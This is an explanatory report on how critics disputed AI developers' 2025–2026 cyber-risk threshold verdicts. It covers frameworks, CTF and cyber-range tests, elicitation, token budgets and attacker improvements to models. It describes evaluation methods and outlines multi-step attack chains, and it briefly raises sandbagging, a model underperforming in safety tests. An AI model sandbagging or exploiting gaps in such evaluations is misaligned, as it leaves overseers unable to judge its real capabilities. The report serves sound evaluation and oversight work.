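# Outside criticism of AI developers' cyber risk verdicts, 2025 and 2026

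## What does it mean to say a model is below a cyber threshold?

AI developers test new models for hacking ability and publish a verdict on whether each one is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Each company writes its own rules for reaching a verdict. In 2025 and 2026, watchdogs, government institutes, independent evaluators and security researchers disputed many of these verdicts. Most of these critics thought the developers had ruled out more danger than their evidence justified, though some thought the companies were exaggerating the danger. Both groups addressed OpenAI's conclusion that its model GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of "Critical", the top level on the company's scale. Within weeks of that verdict, the model took part in a real intrusion.

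### Frameworks and tests

A developer sets out the rules in a safety framework, a published policy that states which capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve such policies, the earliest from September 2023. Nine contain thresholds, which are levels of capability that require stronger safeguards. The policies started as voluntary promises and now have some legal backing. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and define thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

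A developer normally announces its verdict in a system card (some companies call it a model card), a report published alongside the model with test results and safety conclusions. The card can also come out after the model. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one, as Fortune (2025) reported two weeks later.

The simplest test is the capture the flag exercise, or CTF, in which the model breaks into a deliberately flawed program or website and proves it by retrieving a hidden string of text. CTFs are easy to score, and the scores have risen fast. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. A cyber range is closer to real work. The model attempts an attack of many steps on a simulated computer network, for instance getting a foothold on one machine, stealing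 passwords there and moving on to the next. In other tests, the model looks for a vulnerability in real software, which is a flaw an attacker could use, or writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control of the machine. A zero-day is a flaw that the people responsible for the software do not yet know about.

The score on each of these tests depends partly on elicitation, which means the tools, prompts, number of attempts and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. The same model can score much lower with one attempt than with a hundred.

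### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches a threshold if it meets either of two conditions, one about flaws in software and the other about whole attacks.

| | Vulnerability limb | Attack limb |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model automates the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | The model automates cyber operations from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets" |
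| Critical | With tools, the model finds zero-days and builds working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human help | Given only a high-level goal, the model devises and carries out novel attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets |

A hardened target is a system with strong, current defences. OpenAI does not say how strong those defences must be, or how to tell a "hardened" target from a "reasonably hardened" one.

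A model reaches a threshold by meeting either of two conditions, one on attacks and one on vulnerabilities, so a developer that places a model below the threshold has to show that it meets neither. A run on a simulated network mainly tests the attack condition and can leave the vulnerability condition unresolved, while an exploit-writing test does the reverse. OpenAI's High threshold is broader still, since OpenAI describes it as removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations "including by" the two routes, which suggests that a third route would also count.

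Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, is an example of what that level involves. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host machine once the browser opened an HTML file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control. In the post, OpenAI reported benchmark results and the attacks on these two systems, but did not explain how many systems count as "many".

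Under OpenAI's framework, a model at High needs safeguards against misuse before outside release. A model at Critical needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI had not yet specified the Critical safeguards when it published the framework in April 2025, and it committed to halting further development of any Critical model until it had. A verdict of "High but not Critical" therefore affects whether OpenAI may keep developing a model, as well as whether it may release it.

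A model below a threshold can still be harmful. OpenAI ties both levels to severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Much ordinary cybercrime would do less harm than that.

OpenAI also applies the thresholds itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, reads the test results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more study. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion. Its recommendations go to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it still used the 2025 definitions when it rated Astra two weeks later.

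### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and has one for cyber. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches it by giving "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with a model than without one, and Google's baseline is a world with no generative AI. Unlike OpenAI's threshold, which describes feats that a tester could in principle watch a model perform, Google's depends on how much the model helps attackers, which no CTF or cyber range measures directly.

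Google sets an alert threshold below the CCL to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. If Google judges that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include resetting the alert threshold. Google treats a model that reaches no CCL as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier for less extreme dangers, but set no level in that tier for cyber. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced in September 2025 that Google had sharpened its CCL definitions, so verdicts from before and after that date may be based on slightly different tests.

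By contrast, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed "Cyber Operations" as a capability needing investigation in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that METR compared, and left the threshold for a later version. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes this as "Tracked in RSP, but no formal threshold". A model cannot be below a threshold that has not been set, and the missing threshold became a separate dispute.

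### The argument behind a verdict

Developers rarely write out all of their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives one sentence of it in the summary: Sol and the smaller model Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets. This kind of argument is a rule-out, which treats test results as weak enough to exclude a dangerous capability. Reaching that conclusion takes six steps.

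1. The developer has defined the threshold precisely. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, object that words such as "meaningful" and "reasonably" leave the boundary open to interpretation. Some companies have tried numbers. Magic, a developer of coding models, refers to a tenfold cut in the cost of finding new zero-days, and Meta to flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find.

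2. The tests measure what the threshold describes. OpenAI calls its automated tests "proxies", and supplements them with what it calls deep dives, such as expert attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour or evaluations by third parties.

3. The developer tested the model at full strength. OpenAI's stated practice is to use the most capable settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it run commands and use tools. The model must also have been trying. OpenAI's framework covers the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use.

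4. The result fell short of a line that the developer had fixed beforehand. OpenAI has "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, scores settled in advance that signal a possible crossing. The final decision also takes in "holistic judgment" about all the evidence, so a score does not settle the verdict by itself.

5. The shortfall would hold against real targets. A model might fail in a test because the simulated network was harder or stranger than the systems criminals actually attack. It might also fail alone and succeed in the hands of an expert who fixes its mistakes, and Jackson and colleagues fault the frameworks for often leaving unclear which attacker they have in mind.

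6. The verdict stays true after release. Users build better tools, and developers update their models. OpenAI promises to follow new elicitation techniques and reassess its tests as needed, and Google relies on the buffer between its alert threshold and the CCL.

If any step fails, the verdict is unsupported, but it may still be true. Suppose a critic proves that a developer allowed its model too few attempts. Step 3 fails, but the model might still be incapable even with a thousand more attempts. Usually, an outsider can show only that the developer does not know whether the model is below the threshold.

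It is easier to show that a model has a cyber capability than to show that it lacks one. One working attack on a hardened system is strong evidence of ability, whatever the other tests missed. But OpenAI says any single round of elicitation gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in the world, so a failed attempt is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability. OpenAI says it builds this uncertainty into its assessments, but it does not set the size of the margin.

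A developer can also take a position between the two verdicts. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It did not conclude that Astra was Critical until 1 September. In between, it tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, concedes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds "can be challenging".

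### Who disputes the verdicts

Watchdogs, including the Future of Life Institute and individual writers, push for stricter safety practices and work mostly from what the companies publish. For example, Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies on the framework's text in calling the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. Academics such as Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, read the same documents and often have their own method to recommend. Government bodies, especially the UK's AI Security Institute, can test models and safeguards directly, but they generally need the company's cooperation, and they answer to governments with economic interests in AI. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also rely on developers for their deepest access, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms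 with those developers. Security researchers know real attacks firsthand, but they mostly have access to the models that anyone can buy, and many work for firms that sell protection against such attacks.

### The main verdicts, 2025 to 2026

- 15 April 2025: OpenAI states in its new framework that none of its models is yet capable enough to pose severe cyber risks.
- June 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro reaches no CCL in any area, according to Google's Gemini 2.5 technical report (2025).
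- August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5, below High.
- November 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, also below High.
- November 2025: Gemini 3 Pro reaches Google's cyber alert threshold but not the CCL.
- Early 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro gets the same verdict, in the passage of Google's model card reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.
- February 2026: OpenAI deploys the first model it treats as High in cybersecurity.
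- May 2026: OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 Instant as High, a first for its Instant line.
- 9 July 2026: OpenAI's system card places GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna at High and below Critical.
- 7 August 2026: OpenAI cannot rule out Critical for Astra.
- 1 September 2026: OpenAI designates Astra as Critical.
- October 2026: Google publishes its cyber assessment of Gemini 4 Argon in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

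## Did the test results published in 2025 support the verdicts?

In 2025 the leading developers published many cyber scores but said very little about how they reached their verdicts from them. Zach Stein-Perlman made this complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in June, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025). He wrote AI Lab Watch, a blog and scorecard on what AI companies do about safety, and had recently opened AI Safety Claims Analysis, a companion site examining the companies' tests for dangerous capabilities.

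The main criticism concerns the fourth step of a rule-out, in which the developer compares the result with a threshold it set beforehand. Readers of the system cards could usually see the score but not the threshold. Suppose a model solves 59% of a set of hacking challenges. If the developer decided in advance that 60% would signal danger, the model is just below the threshold and its successor will probably cross it. If the threshold is 95%, the model is well below it. If the developer never set a threshold, it can call almost any score too low to signal danger. An outsider who sees only the score can't tell which of these is true.

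Stein-Perlman also thought the companies tested their models too weakly, but the missing line would be a problem however good the tests were.

### OpenAI: Deep Research and o3

The OpenAI example compares a verdict from one system card with a score from another. The verdict comes from OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, which covers two models from April 2025. OpenAI placed both below High because neither could "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level CTFs or complete a realistic cyber range unless the testers supplied part of the solution as code. The score that Stein-Perlman sets against this verdict, 70% on the professional CTFs, comes from OpenAI's *Deep research system card*. Deep Research was an earlier web-browsing product that ran on an early version of o3. OpenAI rated it Medium, one level below High, under the previous version of its framework.

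The percentages below are for the released models. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in twelve attempts.

| Model | High-school CTFs | Collegiate CTFs | Professional CTFs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research, with browsing | 92% | 91% | 70% |
| Deep Research, no browsing | 82% | 55% | 47% |
| o3, no browsing | 89% | 68% | 59% |
| o4-mini, no browsing | 80% | 55% | 41% |

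The 70% is less alarming than it looks because the challenges were public and people post solutions to such challenges online. OpenAI found many runs in which Deep Research had come across crucial steps, or the hidden string itself, in online write-ups. When OpenAI removed those runs, the model's single-attempt success rate on professional challenges fell from 29.6% to 17.7%. The difference between its results with and without browsing was then within the margin of error.

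Stein-Perlman says the model scored 70% without internet access, which does not match the text of the card. The figure may come from a chart in which OpenAI gave the score of a research-only version of the model. That version lacked the final safety training, and OpenAI had adjusted it specifically for the no-browsing test. If it did score 70%, it cannot have looked up the answers, and Stein-Perlman's example is stronger than the table suggests.

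OpenAI never published the score a model would need to meet its High threshold. It wrote that no version of Deep Research met the threshold "even under our most generous estimate", which included the contaminated attempts. So OpenAI apparently had a cutoff, presumably above 70% on the professional challenges. In the o3 card, OpenAI again wrote "sufficiently" instead of giving a number.

OpenAI's second argument was that CTFs make models look better than they are. The model gets one well-defined task, a hint and the assurance that there is a flaw to find, while a real attacker has to chain several flaws together, avoid detection and work out which weaknesses matter. OpenAI concluded on these grounds that releasing Deep Research posed no significant risk to the public. The argument is reasonable, but CTF results can rule out a risk only when the model does badly, because a model that fails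 at simple exercises will probably fail at real attacks too. Once the model solves most of the exercises, the verdict depends on how much harder real attacks are than the exercises, which the CTF score cannot measure.

The cyber range in the o3 card is better evidence. OpenAI built a small imitation of an online shop's network and gave the model a foothold on one machine. From there the model had to:

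1. find the server that builds the shop's software, which had no password protection, and collect an administrator's login details from it;
2. log in to the shop's website and use a publicly documented flaw to upload a program for running commands;
3. find the site's cloud credentials and steal sensitive data from storage.

OpenAI ran this scenario thirty times with only the goal and a login key, thirty with a rough plan, and thirty with partial solution code. An easier second scenario had two machines and a password file left in plain text. The shop in the first scenario is far from a "reasonably hardened" target, since one server has no authentication and the flaw in the web software is already public. A model that cannot rob it without partial solution code very likely does not meet the attack condition for High, and readers can see this without any undisclosed number.

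An outside firm, Pattern Labs, also tested o3 for OpenAI. The model solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It sometimes abandoned its whole strategy after a small setback. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. This conclusion is closer to what Stein-Perlman wanted, because it translates the scores into what a particular kind of attacker would gain.

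OpenAI's verdict on o3 was therefore probably right, but it gave better evidence on whole attacks, which the range tests covered, than on the other route to High, automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The main evidence on that route was a 59% score with no published threshold and a 29% average success rate in Pattern Labs' vulnerability challenges.

In a July follow-up post, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, Stein-Perlman reviewed OpenAI's conclusion that ChatGPT Agent did not reach High capability in cyber. The model performed about as well as o3, and Stein-Perlman still found it "very unclear" which results would have worried the company.

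### Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had two cyber CCLs at the time, one for what a model could do autonomously and one for how much it could help an attacker. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025, updated in May) reports that the March version of the model solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones in a suite of autonomous attacks. On a broader benchmark, it solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google repeated some of the cyber tests on the May version, which solved one fewer easy challenge on the broader benchmark, two more medium ones and the same number of hard ones.

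Google concluded that the model had reached neither CCL but had crossed the alert threshold for helping attackers. It acknowledged that it could therefore no longer assume that the models it built before the next round of tests would stay below the corresponding CCL. It warned that its models might reach that CCL "in the foreseeable future" and promised more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards.

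The card still has no number for the alert threshold or for the CCL. Solving a third of the hard challenges was apparently enough to trigger the alert, but it is unclear whether solving half, or even all twelve, would have reached the CCL. Each challenge is worth about eight percentage points, so solving two or three more could bring a model much closer to that unknown threshold.

Solve rates are also only indirect evidence of how much a model helps an attacker. A model might fail at a long challenge and still save a human hacker weeks of work on parts of it. Google would need to explain how much help a given solve rate indicates, and the summary of results does not include an explanation.

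Even so, the case against Google is the weakest of Stein-Perlman's three on cyber. Stein-Perlman more or less concedes this, writing that the reported results were "low enough to suggest" that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. The model succeeded at one of thirteen hard autonomous challenges, and anyone would expect more from a model that could carry out serious attacks by itself. The remaining complaint is about the future, since unless Google says what would change its verdict, nobody outside the company can check whether it changes the verdict at the right time.

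### Anthropic: Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had set no formal cyber threshold, but according to Stein-Perlman, the company said it had ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities in the model.

Stein-Perlman quotes Anthropic as naming two kinds of test its "key indicators for catastrophic risk". The first was a set of four network CTFs. Opus 4 solved the one easy challenge and one of the three medium ones, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had solved none. The second was a set of three cyber ranges. Anthropic gave no scores for Opus 4 on these and wrote only that it "achieved generally higher performance" than Sonnet 3.7 on all three.

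Stein-Perlman notes that Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of those three ranges, and infers that Opus 4 must have done very well. This is a fair inference, but "generally higher" could also mean the model passed the same two ranges more reliably and got a bit further in the third. If Opus 4 did pass all three, its results on the ranges could no longer rule anything out. Anthropic would then have had to argue that real networks are much harder than its ranges, or point to another test that the model failed. There were also only four network CTF challenges, which is very few to support a conclusion about catastrophic risk.

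Anthropic was clearer about another set of CTFs, in which the model must find inputs that exploit a running program. It argued that a model without these skills is unlikely to carry out attacks alone or to help experts much, so failure is good evidence that the model is safe. It added that a model probably needs to succeed consistently at these tests, at a minimum, to be useful in real operations, because real systems run more complicated software and change quickly. Anthropic named a skill that the dangerous capability requires and then tested for it, which is how a rule-out should work. But readers would still need to know how often a model must succeed for Anthropic to consider it consistent.

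Stein-Perlman gives an example from biology of what can happen without fixed thresholds. When Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, it said that its version of LAB-Bench, a biology test, was saturated and that it no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger. Its report on the Claude 4 models did not repeat or mention that statement. Stein-Perlman says some such changes may be justified, but Anthropic did not explain this one.

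### Replies and later changes

Based on the evidence in the cards, the verdicts on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were probably true, even if they were unsupported. The verdict on Claude Opus 4 is harder to judge because Anthropic withheld the most informative scores.

The companies do not seem to have replied. The post drew thirteen comments on the forum LessWrong, a few of them Stein-Perlman's own, and no commenter identified themselves as company staff. One reader claimed, without giving details, to have used Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than Opus 4, to find zero-days that were being reported to the software's maintainers. If the claim is true, the tests missed something, although finding a flaw is only part of what the frameworks describe.

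Another reader defended high thresholds, arguing that most tests are short and self-contained, so a model can do well on them without the long memory that real projects require. On this view, a developer is right to want very high scores before it worries. OpenAI made a similar point about the limits of CTFs. The argument may well justify setting the threshold at 90% instead of 50%, but it doesn't justify keeping the threshold secret.

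A reader of *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that companies would ever volunteer evidence against themselves, but noted that outsiders can check some results by testing the public models.

Stein-Perlman wrote in a comment that "maybe dangerous capability evals don't really matter", because the results seemed unlikely to change what companies did about safeguards or release. That was too pessimistic for at least one later case, since OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra in August 2026 when it could not rule out the Critical level.

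In the post, Stein-Perlman mainly asked companies to report their results, explain how they interpret them and say what would change their minds, and thought this "should be easy". Better testing and some way of holding companies to account would also be welcome, but would take more effort.

In biology, the companies soon stopped relying on the disputed argument. Stein-Perlman (2025) recounted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that by late August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and based their safety claims on safeguards. The change came later in cyber. Axios reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High, and in February 2026 the company deployed the first model it treated as High. A developer that applies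 the safeguards whenever it is in doubt has less need to prove whether a model has crossed the threshold, at least until the model approaches the next one.

Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Safety Claims Analysis in September 2025, so the site never covered the November verdicts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or Gemini 3 Pro.

### What eight companies disclosed

The Future of Life Institute compared the tests that eight companies had disclosed by November 2025, and the table below shows the cyber part of that comparison. The institute also grades companies in its AI Safety Index. Kulp (2025) reported in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* that few of that season's grades were above a C.

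| Company and model | Cyber tests disclosed | Classification recorded by the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Public benchmarks, 23 private CTFs, ranges of 25 to 50 machines | Ongoing assessment, no formal threshold |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | CTFs, five range scenarios, outside tests by Pattern Labs | Tracked as part of safety monitoring |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CTFs at three levels of difficulty, a benchmark of key attack skills | Neither CCL reached, alert threshold crossed |
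| Meta, Llama 4 | A general description of its threat modelling and challenges | None |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Tests of cyber knowledge and of the model acting as a hacking agent | None |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Nothing | None |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Nothing | None |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Nothing | None |

The three companies Stein-Perlman criticized were among the most open in the industry, having published enough for a critic to find fault with. Three of the Chinese developers published nothing about cyber. Meta described its approach but, as Stein-Perlman had noted in June, did not share its results.

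Some of the testing had also improved since the spring. OpenAI had gone from two range scenarios to five, though the institute described these as light to medium in difficulty. Anthropic's ranges now had dozens of machines, and an outside security firm, Irregular, had helped write its private CTFs.

There was less sign of progress on the missing thresholds. The institute's entry for Anthropic's biology tests mentions thresholds for ruling a danger in or out, but no company's cyber entry mentions any. Anthropic could therefore publish thresholds, at least in biology, although Stein-Perlman had called two of its earlier ones "absurd". In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

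## Were the models tested at full strength?

Publishing a threshold achieves little if the developer's tests fail to show what the model can do. A model may score low because it lacks the skill, or because the tester got less out of it than someone else could. To rule out a dangerous capability, a developer has to exclude the second explanation, and the sensible standard is to test the model as a capable attacker would use it. If criminals would give the model a debugger and fifty attempts, its score on one attempt without a debugger is poor evidence of what they could achieve with it.

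The third step of a rule-out is that the models were tested at full strength. This also affects the sixth step, that the verdict stays true after release, because people keep finding better ways to run a model once they have it.

In the June 2025 post, Stein-Perlman also accused the companies of weak elicitation. Testers sometimes withheld important tools, or let a model fail because it gave up early or put its answer in the wrong format. Real users can fix all of these problems. He said his examples were cherry-picked because companies disclose too little for a systematic analysis. His clearest cyber example was a test by Meta.

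### The CyberSecEval 2 re-run

Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models, in April 2024. In some of the tests, the model had to find an input that exploited a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write more data into a piece of memory than the memory can hold. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1, and no model did well. Meta's researchers concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

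Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, reran the tests. They thought Meta had made the task unrealistically hard. Meta had shown the model a whole source file and required it to give only the answer, so it could not reason in writing, run the program or correct an answer that was almost right. Glazunov and Brand let the model reason in writing and gave it a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, with up to 16 steps per attempt. GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the buffer overflow tests were then as follows.

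| Set-up | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, repeated by Glazunov and Brand | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning and tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Stein-Perlman describes this as an increase from 5% to 100%, which is correct but combines two changes. Reasoning and tools raised the score to 0.71 on a single attempt, and repeated attempts raised it to 1.00. With Meta's prompt, the model reached only 0.20 even with twenty attempts.

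The gains were smaller elsewhere. On a harder set of memory tests, GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76 with tools and twenty attempts, but the score fell to 0.55 after Glazunov and Brand removed an easy unintended solution to some of the problems. Tools also did almost nothing for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.04 on one attempt at the buffer overflows. Better elicitation brings out ability a model already has, and GPT-3.5 Turbo apparently had little.

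Meta's conclusion was still right. Glazunov and Brand thought models needed to improve substantially before they would make much difference to a security researcher's daily work, partly because these exercises, like CTFs, always contained a bug to find. But Meta's scores could not support its conclusion, because a much more capable model might also have scored badly under the same restrictions.

### One attempt or several

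Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of its tries at a challenge, and the tries are independent. The chance of ten failures in a row is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the model has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. With thirty tries, the chance is about 96%. A developer could honestly report 10%, 65% or 96% for the same model, depending on how many tries it allowed.

The calculation works for a single challenge but not for an average over many. A model that averages 10% might have a one-in-ten chance on every challenge, or it might always solve a tenth of them and never solve the rest, in which case more tries would add nothing. Real models are somewhere in between. OpenAI's Deep Research succeeded on 29.6% of single attempts at the professional CTFs. With that chance on every challenge, it would have solved over 98% of them within twelve attempts. It solved 70%, so some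 of the challenges were probably close to impossible for it.

Testers often calculate a model's score for a given number of attempts from a larger number of attempts. If c out of n attempts succeed, the chance that a random selection of k attempts contains at least one success is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI calculated o3's twelve-attempt scores from 16 attempts. By this formula, a challenge that o3 solved in one of the 16 attempts would count as 75% solved.

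Whether to measure success over one attempt or several depends on the target. Wei and colleagues, a team led from Princeton University, distinguish between targets an attacker can reset and targets that retain the effects of earlier attempts. Someone with a copy of a program on their own computer can attack it as often as they like without anyone noticing, and can usually tell at once when an attack has worked, so the score over many attempts is the realistic measure. A login page may lock the account after a few failures, and a website may block the attacker's address. Against these targets, the attacker may get only one real chance, so the single-attempt score is more informative.

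Attackers who don't care whom they hit can make one attempt on each of a thousand similar companies, and a 10% success rate would give them about a hundred victims.

Both measures therefore matter under OpenAI's framework. Attackers can mostly look for zero-days and write exploits in private, with repeated tries, so a developer should test the vulnerability condition with many attempts. An attacker targeting one particular hardened network has closer to a single chance.

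Stein-Perlman's complaint about single attempts concerned tests of how well models do AI research. Google DeepMind's score on one of these tests rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Developers already allowed more attempts in cyber tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists 12 attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5 and between 10 and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reports finding no information about elicitation for five of the eight companies it covers.

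### Larger computing budgets

A model can also work for longer within one attempt. Testers usually end an attempt after a fixed number of tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that models read and write. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done the most to find out what models can do with more tokens.

For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, the institute and the security firm Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used a tool that condensed the model's earlier work so the model could keep going. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

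*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) reports data on ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 71 CTF challenges, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The bar for "still improving" was low, though, since a model only had to be gaining at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens.

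The ten models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, both of which the company placed below High. Larger budgets would probably not have changed those verdicts, because AISI found that older models gained relatively little from them. According to AISI, models began to gain more from larger budgets in November 2025, the month of the verdicts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Gemini 3 Pro. From then on, a low score with no stated budget is much weaker evidence of low capability.

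The results at 100 million tokens, the budget AISI used for its cyber ranges, are more mixed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected further gains beyond it. McFadyen and colleagues used a newer version of the model, which levelled off at a high score before the limit. Three of the other four models were still improving at the limit. The oldest had also levelled off, probably because it was too weak to get further.

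More tokens don't help with everything. When McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual budget on a set of software engineering tasks, scores rose by 0.3 percentage points, and the models gained almost nothing on medical questions. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work. A model can do this when hacking, by running an exploit and seeing whether it works.

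A fixed token limit also affects the longest tasks most. AISI estimates that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. On one AISI range, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a limit below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of the models could complete it. AISI also estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million, they have the same success rate on tasks that take roughly 14 hours.

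The tests now also limit how much evaluators can learn about the strongest models. AISI found that, with only 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest of its narrow cyber tasks, which run up to 12 hours. A larger token budget cannot reveal much more on tasks that a model already solves.

### What attackers and outsiders can add

Wei and colleagues wanted to know how much an attacker with very little money could improve a model. They used an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, and a set of CTFs from a competition for high-school students. They allowed eight hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, or the equivalent, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker in their scenario had no help from experts or from stronger models. The team tried five methods:

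- repeating the attempt;
- allowing more steps in each attempt;
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure;
- training the model further on 33 of its own successful runs;
- having the model redesign the procedure it follows.

On 36 test challenges, the model had a single-attempt success rate of 58%. Rewriting the instructions, the best method within the budget, raised this to over 81%. Part of the gain came from allowing several attempts instead of one. But rewriting the instructions also worked better than repetition alone, so even a score over many attempts can understate how often an attacker would succeed.

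The result applies mainly to targets that an attacker can reset. When only one attempt counts, the attacker has to improve the model beforehand, and the team found that the methods for doing so usually needed more computing power. The high-school challenges are also very different from hardened systems. The study is better evidence that fixed tests underestimate models than that any particular verdict was wrong.

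In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe a test they ran for Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. They invited outside teams to enter AI agents in a March 2025 hacking competition with $7,500 in prizes. They chose 20 challenges hard enough that they expected Palisade's own agent to solve about half. It solved 14, and four of the seven AI entrants solved 19.

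The work put into an entry did not predict its success very well. Of the teams that solved 19 challenges, one had spent about 500 hours developing its agent and another had spent 17. Palisade got the same score with a second agent, Anthropic's off-the-shelf Claude Code with a prompt for solving CTFs.

In a larger competition later that month, the same Claude Code agent solved 5 of 62 challenges, while the best AI entrant solved 20. About two-thirds of the challenges required interacting with another machine, which Palisade had not built its agents to do. If Palisade had been the only tester, it would have reported 5 out of 62 and might have blamed the model. The teams entered whole agents, so differences between the underlying models may explain some of the gap, but how Palisade built its agent clearly mattered.

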